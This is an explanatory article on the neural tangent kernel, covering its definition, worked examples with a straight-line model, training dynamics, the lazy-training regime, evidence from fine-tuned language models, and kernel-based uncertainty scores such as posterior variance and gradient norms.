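# Scoring neural network outputs with the neural tangent kernel

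## What the tangent kernel is and what an output score is for

The neural tangent kernel is a function that takes two inputs to a neural network and returns a number for how similarly the network's outputs on them would respond to a small change in its parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) as a tool for analysing training, and showed that it governs how a network's outputs change during gradient descent. Researchers have since also used it to compute scores for individual outputs of a trained network, hoping that a high score will mark an output as doubtful.

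A network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, and a long list of parameters θ, the numbers adjusted during training. In ordinary use θ is fixed and x varies, but the tangent kernel is built from how the output changes when x is fixed and the parameters shift slightly. The gradient g(x) lists these rates of change, with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one chosen output changes as that parameter changes. For example, an entry of 3 means that raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

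The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

A large positive value means a parameter change that raises the output at x also tends to raise it at x′. If the value is zero, a small step along the output's gradient at x leaves the output at x′ roughly unchanged. If it is negative, a small step that raises the output at x lowers it at x′. The kernel of an input with itself is the squared length of the gradient at that input, which measures how sensitive the output is to the parameters overall.

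### A worked example

The smallest useful case is a model with two parameters, f(x) = wx + b, which is a straight line with slope w and intercept b. Raising w by a small amount changes the output by x times that amount, and raising b changes it by the amount itself, so the gradient at x is (x, 1). At the inputs 1, 2 and −1 the gradients are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table of kernel values between all pairs is their Gram matrix:

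| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| x = −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A step of 0.1 along the gradient of input 2 raises w by 0.2 and b by 0.1. The output at 2 then rises by 0.5, the output at 1 rises by 0.3, and the output at −1 falls by 0.1. These changes equal the middle row of the table multiplied by 0.1.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are never negative, and they divide the total squared length of the gradients among perpendicular directions. Here the total is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, and the eigenvalues are 7, 2 and 0. Most of the squared length lies along one direction and the rest along a second. The third eigenvalue is 0 because the model has only two parameters, so its gradients span at most two directions.

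The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so here it is zero. A zero determinant means that at least one gradient is redundant. In this case (2, 1) equals 1.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (−1, 1), and so the response at input 2 to any small change in w and b follows from the responses at 1 and −1. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and with a smallest eigenvalue of zero it is infinite. Taking the inputs two at a time gives finite values:

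| Inputs | Eigenvalues | Determinant | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6.85 and 0.15 | 1 | 47 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and −1 | 5.30 and 1.70 | 9 | 3.1 |

For two gradients, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. The gradients at 1 and 2 point in nearly the same direction, which makes the area small and the condition number high. Those at 1 and −1 are perpendicular and equally long, so their condition number is 1, the lowest possible. Yet the pair 2 and −1 has a larger determinant because (2, 1) is a longer vector. The determinant therefore depends on both the angle between the gradients and their lengths. Doubling every gradient would multiply each determinant in the table by 16 and leave the condition numbers unchanged. The condition number still depends on the gradients' relative lengths, so two perpendicular gradients of lengths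 1 and 10 have a condition number of 100.

The condition number also affects numerical accuracy when a score requires solving equations that involve the Gram matrix. With a condition number of 47, a small relative error in the inputs can grow up to 47-fold in the solution.

Real networks usually have far more parameters than there are inputs to compare, so the determinant need not be zero, but near-redundancy is common. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed kernels on 1,000 images and found that the smallest eigenvalue for one deep convolutional network was close to zero. An approximation of the same kernel that takes less compute had a smallest eigenvalue above 0.001. The difference is tiny, but the smallest eigenvalue is the denominator of the condition number, so the two condition numbers differed greatly.

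### Finite networks, infinite networks and hidden states

In the straight-line model the gradient does not depend on w or b, but in a real network it depends on the parameters, so the kernel changes during training. The empirical kernel is the tangent kernel of a finite network at its current parameters, usually after training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel converges to a function that stays constant throughout training as the layer widths go to infinity. This infinite-width kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its random starting weights. In their experiment with four-layer networks, the kernel at width 500 varied between random starts and grew noticeably over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

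The infinite-width kernel is convenient for proofs, but it does not reflect the features that a particular network has learned. Mohamadi and colleagues do not use it, partly for that reason. The empirical kernel is the one to use for scoring a trained model's outputs, and theorems about the infinite-width kernel do not automatically apply to it.

Parameter gradients can also be confused with hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of activations that a network computes at a given layer and, in a language model, at a given position in the text. It comes out of a single forward pass and has perhaps a few thousand entries, whereas the gradient has one for every parameter. The two are related at the last layer. If the output is v · h(x), a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state h(x), then its derivative with respect to the weights v is h(x) itself, so the last layer contributes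 h(x) · h(x′) to the kernel. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this inner product of final hidden states the conjugate kernel and points out that it is one additive part of the tangent kernel for any network that ends in a fully connected layer.

The rest of the tangent kernel comes from the earlier layers. The weights of an earlier fully connected layer contribute a product of two inner products, one between the activations entering the layer and one between the derivatives flowing back to it from the output. A Gram matrix built from a middle layer's hidden states gives only the first of these inner products. It may still be a useful measure of similarity, but its eigenvalues are not those of the tangent kernel.

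### From many outputs to one number

So far the network has had a single output. A classifier has one for each class, usually a raw score, or "logit", that a final step turns into a probability. Each logit has its own gradient, so the kernel of two inputs is a table with a row and a column for every class. With a thousand classes, the table has a million entries for each pair of inputs. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, developed faster ways to compute the full table, but storing it is still a problem. Mohamadi and colleagues estimate that even for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the full kernel takes over 1.8 terabytes.

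Most researchers therefore reduce the table to one number. Some use a single logit, while Mohamadi and colleagues take the kernel of the rescaled sum of all the logits. They prove that, for a randomly initialised network, the relative gap between this kernel and the full one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The proof does not cover trained networks. It also relies on the entries that link different classes becoming negligible, but in most practical networks the measured entries were far from negligible.

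Engel and colleagues instead add up the kernels of matching outputs and divide by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. The division stops inputs with very long gradients from dominating. It also discards the gradient length, which some other scores depend on, so every input has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself.

Whether to differentiate the logit or the probability matters just as much. In a two-class model with one logit, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), so a score built on probabilities also depends on the model's confidence. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Two outputs with identical logit gradients can therefore differ more than 600-fold in the squared length of their probability gradients.

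Scoring text also requires choosing how to combine the probabilities of several tokens. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of one), selects one, and repeats the process, so a twenty-token answer takes twenty predictions. Multiplying the probabilities of the selected tokens gives a figure that shrinks exponentially with length, which makes long and short answers hard to compare. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, average the token probabilities and take the gradient of the average.

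Averaging lets the tokens' gradients reinforce or cancel one another. If two tokens have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the average gradient is (0.5, 1), with a squared length of 1.25, whereas the average of their squared lengths is 3.5. Another option is to keep a separate gradient for each token or sampled answer and summarise the Gram matrix of those gradients. These procedures can rank the same texts differently, so a result about "the" tangent kernel of a language model means little unless readers know which output was differentiated and how the gradients were combined.

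### Uncertainty, unfamiliarity and error

A score gives each output a number so that people can rank the outputs and then check, withhold or study the ones at the top. Scores are needed because networks give little warning when they fail. Grünefeld and colleagues observe that language models answer in the same authoritative tone whether or not their training supports the answer. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that the purpose of measuring uncertainty is to learn when a model needs more training or a human needs to step in, especially in uses such as diagnostic medicine.

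"Doubtful" can mean several things, however. One is that the output is uncertain. Many parameter settings may fit the training data about equally well, and Bayesian statistics treats them as a distribution of plausible settings, called the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right parameters. It shows up when plausible settings give different outputs, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and would remain even if the right parameters were known.

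Suppose two parameter settings are equally plausible and the question has a yes-or-no answer. If both settings give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5, as with a fair coin. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the settings disagree. Grünefeld and colleagues use a variance decomposition that separates these cases. The total variance is 0.25 in both. When the settings agree, all of it is aleatoric, but when they disagree, 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

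Unfamiliarity is a relation between an input and the training data. An out-of-distribution input, such as a handwritten digit shown to a network that has only seen photographs of clothing, comes from a different source than the training data. Epistemic uncertainty need not be high on such inputs, although many tests rest on the assumption that it is. Grünefeld and colleagues give the counterexample of a linear classifier, which divides its inputs with a straight boundary. It cannot have high epistemic uncertainty about a point far from that boundary, even if the point is also far from all the training examples. A score that fails to flag out-of-distribution inputs may therefore still be a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty.

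An output is an error when it disagrees with the truth. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat a popular misconception can answer a familiar question wrongly, even when every plausible parameter setting gives the same answer. It can also guess correctly on an unfamiliar question where those settings disagree. Work on language models often calls errors hallucinations, meaning fluent outputs that are false or unsupported, and each study has its own rule for deciding which outputs count. A score's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that it will detect false sentences.

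### AUROC and calibration

The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a wrong answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three wrong answers score 9, 6 and 2, and three right answers score 5, 3 and 1. The wrong answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

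The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring these scores would not change it. It also doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a detector of rare errors look more useful than it is. Suppose 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a threshold flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. A reviewer then receives 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about one flag in six is justified.

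Calibration is separate from ranking and applies to scores that people read as probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns an 80% chance of being right, about 80% are right. If only 60% are, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still rank its answers poorly. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A model can also rank perfectly and be badly calibrated, as it would be if it assigned 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one.

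Unlike probabilities, gradient lengths and determinants have no natural scale, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their score contains an unknown constant, which drops out when they rank one model's outputs but not when they compare models. They trained a classifier on the scores of three language models to predict whether answers were correct, but it did no better than chance on a fourth.

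## How the kernel describes training, and where the description fails

Researchers build scores from the tangent kernel, rather than another similarity measure, because its value for two inputs determines how strongly an error at one changes the prediction at the other during gradient descent. If the kernel never changed, it would account for everything a network learns from its data. But it stays nearly constant only under certain conditions, which many real networks do not meet.

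### From one update to the gradient-flow equation

Gradient descent computes a loss, which is a number for how wrong the outputs are, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Take one training example with input x₁ and target y₁, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f(x₁) − y₁)². If the output rises slightly, the loss changes by the error f(x₁) − y₁ times that rise. The output in turn responds to the parameters at the rates listed in g(x₁). A step with learning rate η therefore changes the parameters by

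Δθ = −η (f(x₁) − y₁) g(x₁)

The same step also moves the output at every other input x. For a small step, that movement is the inner product of g(x) with the parameter change:

Δf(x) ≈ g(x) · Δθ = −η K(x, x₁) (f(x₁) − y₁)

Suppose the straight-line model starts with w and b at 0, so that every output is 0, and takes one training step on the input 2 with target 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is −1, so the parameters change by the same amounts as in the earlier worked example, and the outputs at 2, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Training on this one example changes all three outputs, each in proportion to the kernel value between its input and 2.

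With many training examples, the effects add up. Letting the steps become very small and very frequent gives the gradient-flow equation, in which t is training time:

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ) (f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The error on each training example shifts the prediction at x, and the kernel determines how much weight that error gets. For losses other than squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error. With cross-entropy, a common loss in classification, the derivative for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct.

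The equation holds for differentiable networks of any width, as long as K_t is computed at the current parameters, but it assumes plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) argues that early in training Adam acts much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of g(x) with the signs of g(x₁). In the straight-line model, the signs of (2, 1) are (1, 1), so a sign-based step on the input 2 leaves the output for input −1 unchanged, whereas a plain gradient step lowers it. The ordinary tangent kernel of a language model may therefore misdescribe the updates the model received.

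### Training with a fixed kernel

Suppose now that the kernel stays constant and the loss is the squared loss. Write the errors on the training examples as a list e, and their Gram matrix as K. The gradient-flow equation becomes de/dt = −ηKe, and its solution is

e(t) = exp(−ηKt) e(0)

Any list of errors is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of K. The matrix exponential multiplies each component by exp(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue of that eigenvector, so components with larger eigenvalues shrink faster.

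The inputs 1 and 2 in the straight-line model have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 6.85 and 0.15. In the pattern with the large eigenvalue, both errors have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. Let both outputs start at 0, with a target of 1 at input 1 and a target of 0 at input 2:

| Learning rate × time | Error left, eigenvalue 6.85 | Error left, eigenvalue 0.15 | Output at 1 (target 1) | Output at 2 (target 0) |
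|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 86% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0% | 48% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The outputs for both inputs quickly move to a compromise value and only slowly separate. The output at input 2 starts on target, moves away and comes back. The slow pattern takes 47 times as long to halve as the fast one, and 47 is the condition number of this Gram matrix. Raising the learning rate η helps only up to a point, because each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ, and a learning rate above 2/6.85, or about 0.29, makes the fast pattern grow.

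When an eigenvalue is zero, the corresponding part of the error never shrinks. This happens when the straight-line model trains on all three inputs, because a straight line can't fit every set of three points.

Jacot and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for a very wide network on 512 images of handwritten digits. The three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading pattern was almost constant across the images, so such a network corrects the overall level of its outputs about 42 times faster than it learns the next pattern. They offer this as a reason to stop training early, because the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. This is not always true. In the table above, the two targets differ only in the slow pattern.

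If every eigenvalue is positive, the training errors go to zero. The prediction at a new input x then settles at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where α = K⁻¹(y − f₀)

Here f₀ stands for the outputs before training and y for the list of targets. This is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values and chooses the weights to fit the training targets. In the example, the weights are 5 for input 1 and −3 for input 2. The kernel values between input −1 and these two inputs are 0 and −1, so the prediction at −1 is 5 × 0 + (−3) × (−1) = 3. The line through the two training points, 2 − x, also gives 3.

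The Gram matrix has a small eigenvalue, which makes the weights large compared with the targets and the prediction sensitive to changes in the targets. For example, raising the target at input 1 by 0.1 raises the prediction at −1 by 0.3. The starting function f₀ also leaves a random remainder in predictions away from the training data, which is one source of the Gaussian-process variances that some uncertainty scores use.

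### Conditions for a fixed kernel

Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers fully connected networks whose layers grow infinitely wide one after another. The weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, and each layer divides its sums by the square root of the width. The nonlinearity must be smooth, with a bounded second derivative, and the total training signal over the training period must stay bounded. The ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Jacot and colleagues still used ReLU in their experiments, and they remark that the smoothness assumptions do not seem strictly necessary.

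Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, turned this into a statement about the network itself. They compare it with the linearised network, its first-order Taylor approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + g₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This approximation is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input. Its gradient is always g₀(x), so its kernel never changes and the solution above is exact. Lee and colleagues proved that, for squared loss, the gap between a network of width n and its linearised version is at most a constant times 1/√n throughout training. The theorem holds when the learning rate is below a threshold, n is sufficiently large, and the infinite-width kernel has only positive eigenvalues on the training data. Under these conditions, the total distance the parameters move stays bounded as their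 number grows, so each weight moves less in a wider network, but these small movements still add up to a finite change in the output.

The approximation also worked in some networks of practical size. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearised version. For finite networks, the empirical kernel at the start of training predicted the outputs better than the infinite-width kernel did. But the error grew with dataset size, and under cross-entropy loss it could become much larger late in training. Lee and colleagues suggest that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime.

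Large width is one way to make a model behave like its linearisation around the starting point, but not the only one. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this behaviour "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). They showed that multiplying the output by a large enough factor makes almost any model lazy, provided that its output starts near zero.

A model with a single parameter u shows why scaling up the output keeps the kernel nearly constant during training. Let the output be α(u² − 1), where α is the scale, and let the target be 1. Training starts at u = 1, where the output is 0. The gradient is 2αu, so the kernel is 4α²u². Reaching the target requires u² = 1 + 1/α, so training multiplies the kernel by 1 + 1/α. With α = 1 the kernel doubles, but with α = 100 it grows by only 1%. At a larger scale, a smaller parameter change is enough to reach the target, and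 the gradient hardly changes over that short distance. If the output did not start near zero, the scale would also magnify the initial error and cancel the advantage.

### Feature learning and alignment with the labels

A lazy network cannot learn features, which are new internal representations suited to its task. The gradients at initialization fix how similar any two inputs are, and training only changes how those similarities are combined. If photographs of cats and dogs are nearly identical under the initial kernel, the network learns to separate them slowly throughout training, because the difference between them lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

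The kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit because of how the standard scaling sets the sizes of weights and updates as the width grows, not because of infinite width alone. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) takes limits of the entire training procedure and calculates one in which features do develop. The learning rate matters too. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort and colleagues, 2020) describes the fixed-kernel regime as one that suitably initialised wide networks reach at small learning rates.

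In narrower networks, the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 towards a target that differed from the starting output by a single eigenvector pattern. With a fixed kernel, the output would move in a straight line, and the widest networks came closest to this. The narrower networks deviated more but converged faster. Jacot and colleagues suggest they converged faster because their kernels had grown, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

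The kernel can also change direction, and it tends to turn towards the labels. A two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · (Wx), shows how this can happen. The matrix W turns the input into hidden features and the vector a weights them, so the last layer contributes the inner product of Wx and Wx′ to the kernel. Let the targets be +1 or −1, and let u be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target. While the outputs are still close to zero, gradient descent on W stretches the hidden features along u. This adds a term proportional to (u · x)(u · x′) to the kernel. The term is positive when x and x′ lie on the same side along u, as inputs with the same label usually do, and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

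A standard measure of this agreement is kernel alignment:

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The numerator adds the kernel values of pairs whose labels match and subtracts those of pairs whose labels differ. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the overall size of the labels and of the kernel, ‖K‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the inputs 1 and 2 in the straight-line model, the alignment is 0.95 if both labels are +1 and 0.07 if they are +1 and −1. Labels with high alignment lie along large-eigenvalue directions, so a model with a fixed kernel learns them quickly. Some detectors of unfamiliar images use the alignment that training produces.

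In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the link between alignment and learning speed on handwritten digits. They pretrained a classifier on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the pretrained kernel aligned with the labels of a training set of mostly rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn that set.

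Much of the change in the kernel may come early. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports on a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kind of layers as a language model, trained for 800 passes over its data. The kernel on ten training images moved sharply towards a reference kernel within the first 50 passes, and its pattern of values was virtually unchanged from pass 219 onwards. Ten images are a small sample, but the result illustrates how a kernel can be nearly constant for most of training and still differ greatly from the kernel at the start.

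### The kernel of a trained network

Because the kernel changes during training, most scores use the empirical kernel of the trained network. Two networks of the same design share one infinite-width kernel even if they trained on different data. The empirical kernel at the start of training depends on the network's random initial weights, but not on anything the network has learned. Only the kernel at the trained parameters includes the learned features.

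That kernel describes what a further small update would do, and not how the network reached its current predictions. Adding up the gradient-flow equation over the whole of training gives the history:

f_T(x) − f₀(x) = −η ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ) (f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt

The training history depends on the kernel and the errors at every moment. The final kernel K_T describes only the end of training, when the training errors may already be close to zero. A training example can have a large final kernel value with x but have contributed little to the prediction, because the network fitted that example before the two inputs became similar. In the one-parameter model with α = 1, linear extrapolation from the trained parameter back to the starting one gives an initial output of −0.17, while the true value is 0. At α = 100, where the kernel is nearly fixed, the discrepancy is only about 0.0025.

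*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, states that the empirical kernel depends on the chosen data points, the current parameters and the way the network is parameterised. The model f(x) = abx illustrates the last dependence. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. At x = 1 its gradient with respect to a and b is (b, a), so the kernel of that input with itself is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. The weights of neighbouring layers in a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way without changing the function. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs on every input and still receive different gradient-norm scores.

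### Tests on fine-tuned language models

How well a kernel computed at one point in training represents the rest of training depends on how much the kernel changes. For language models, most of the evidence concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. A kernel computed at the pretrained parameters describes fine-tuning well if the output changes approximately as its linearisation predicts and the gradients stay approximately what they were before fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues call these two conditions together kernel behaviour.

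Malladi and colleagues tested this in 2022 on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that predicts missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets for each setting. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For example, the model classified a film review by choosing "great" or "terrible" to complete a short sentence after the review.

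Kernel regression came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 88.3% accuracy on film-review sentiment, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, it reached only 56.0%, against 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues attribute that failure to the prompt, which was little more than a colon and gave no hint of the task. This explanation fits their theory that if a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, a wide enough model already nearly solves it and needs to change very little.

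The count of eight depends on generous thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand. A linearised model passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The gradients counted as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel entries was below 2, so entries could on average change by nearly twice their original size. Kernel regression can also work well on a task where fine-tuning does not follow the kernel. This happened with Adam on a news-topic task, apparently because the best results came from a larger learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that, in language models at the same training loss, fine-tuning with a high learning rate moves the hidden states further from those of the original model than a low rate does.

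Later work has tried to make fine-tuning lazy or to prove that it is. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the infinite-width theory to networks that start from pretrained weights, including transformer decoders, the building blocks of most current language models. It proves that the kernel stays stable if the network is wide enough.

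In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) instead penalised moving away from the pretrained parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They compared the result with its linearisation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence was 0.21 without the penalty and 0.14 with a fairly strong one, at almost the same accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced the divergence to 0.11 but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The trend was uneven, and on a sentiment task some weak penalties left the model slightly further from its linearisation than no penalty.

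Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also asked whether the kernel's condition number before fine-tuning predicts accuracy afterward. When they tuned the same set of matrices on four datasets, a higher condition number went with lower accuracy. Four datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, and the relation did not hold when they varied which matrices they tuned on one dataset, IMDb film reviews. There, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

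Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each with about eight billion parameters, during LoRA fine-tuning on financial text in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. The kernels changed, but their cosine similarity to the starting kernels stayed above 0.99. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies directions that already exist, and use the starting kernel to select helpful training data.

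Cosine similarity can miss changes that matter for other purposes, because it ignores overall scale and depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the straight-line example with inputs 1 and 2, setting the smaller eigenvalue to zero gives a matrix whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.9998, but the determinant falls from 1 to 0 and the condition number rises from 47 to infinity. A score that depends on small eigenvalues could therefore change completely during fine-tuning even if the cosine similarity stays high.

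The type of training also appears to make a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared publicly released language models with their linearisations around the models from which they started. Four had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Two had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers:

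| Kind of fine-tuning | Models | KL divergence from the linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Supervised | 2 | 12.7 and 17.9 |

The kernel showed the same contrast. On 256 samples from a three-billion-parameter model, its entries barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed substantially under supervised fine-tuning. The released models also differ in their training data, among other things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A linearised model will also look accurate whenever training has hardly changed the predictions.

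Many current models go through several of these stages in turn. Two of the four reinforcement-learning models in the comparison started from one of the two supervised models. Their linearisations work well around that supervised model, but the training that produced it was far outside the lazy regime. The finished model's kernel may therefore resemble the kernel at the start of its last training stage and still be a poor guide to how the model learned most of what it can do. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, which none of these tests on language models covers. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), a theoretical study of how performance improves with more data, assumes that the kernels of real transformers evolve. Its result requires the decay rate of their eigenvalues to stay within fixed limits and the kernel's total drift, measured through a regularised inverse, to stay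 bounded.

Even reinforcement learning does not stay in the lazy regime indefinitely. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearised approximation began to break down. The model solved more of the problems it had failed before training, but it also began to fail easy ones it had previously solved.

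## Deriving uncertainty scores from the kernel

An uncertainty score for a trained network relies on linearising the network around its trained parameters θ*. This linearisation must remain accurate across the other parameter settings that the data still allow, but the kernel need not have stayed constant during training. If those parameter settings follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance of any output can be computed from its gradient and the parameter covariance. The two main scores, the kernel posterior variance and the gradient-norm score, are based on different assumptions about this covariance.

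### From parameter variance to output variance

The linearised network f_lin(x) is now the trained output f(x; θ*) plus g(x) · (θ − θ*). Let θ have a Gaussian distribution with mean θ* and covariance matrix C. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each parameter, and the other entries record how pairs of parameters vary together. Only the second term varies with θ, so the output variance is

Var f_lin(x) = g(x)ᵀ C g(x)

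The straight-line model wx + b has gradient (x, 1) with respect to (w, b). If w and b each have variance 0.01 and vary independently, the output variance is 0.02 at both x = 1 and x = −1. If their covariance is instead −0.009, so that a larger slope tends to come with a lower intercept, the output variance is 0.002 at x = 1 and 0.038 at x = −1. The gradients at the two points have the same length, so the difference comes from the parameter covariance C.

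This result is exact for a straight line, but for a network it ignores any curvature in how the output depends on the parameters. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) points out that single-network methods generally use this expression and differ in how they choose C.

### Conditioning on the training inputs

One way to choose C is to apply Bayes' rule. If every parameter has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1, the outputs at x and x′ have prior covariance g(x) · g(x′), which is the tangent kernel K(x, x′). Any set of outputs is jointly Gaussian, so the linearised network is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) whose covariance is the tangent kernel.

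Now observe a target at one training input x₁, and suppose it equals the output plus Gaussian noise of variance s². The variance left at x is

V(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, x₁)² / (K(x₁, x₁) + s²)

The first term is the variance before the observation, and the second is the amount that the observation removes. It removes most of the variance when the gradient at x points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at x₁. In the straight-line model, one observation at input 2 with noise variance 0.1 has these effects:

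| Input | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.80 |

With many training inputs, the same rule gives the kernel posterior variance:

V(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X)[K + s²I]⁻¹K(X, x)

Here X is the set of training inputs, K(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, K alone is the Gram matrix of the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse corrects for overlap between training examples, so two near-duplicates don't count as separate pieces of information.

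The same quantity has a second form, written in terms of parameters instead of training examples. If G is the matrix whose rows are the training gradients, then

V(x) = g(x)ᵀ [I + GᵀG/s²]⁻¹ g(x)

The matrix in the middle is the covariance C of the parameters after training. Along an eigenvector of GᵀG with eigenvalue λ, the data reduce the variance from 1 to s²/(λ + s²). The variance therefore becomes small in directions where the training gradients have large components, and keeps its prior value in directions orthogonal to all of them.

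Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, use this form to score neural networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They show that, as the noise goes to zero, V(x) becomes the squared distance between the test gradient and the span of the training gradients (the set of all their weighted sums). *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reaches the same limit by considering the parameters. Without noise, their posterior keeps the prior's variance only in directions that leave every training prediction unchanged.

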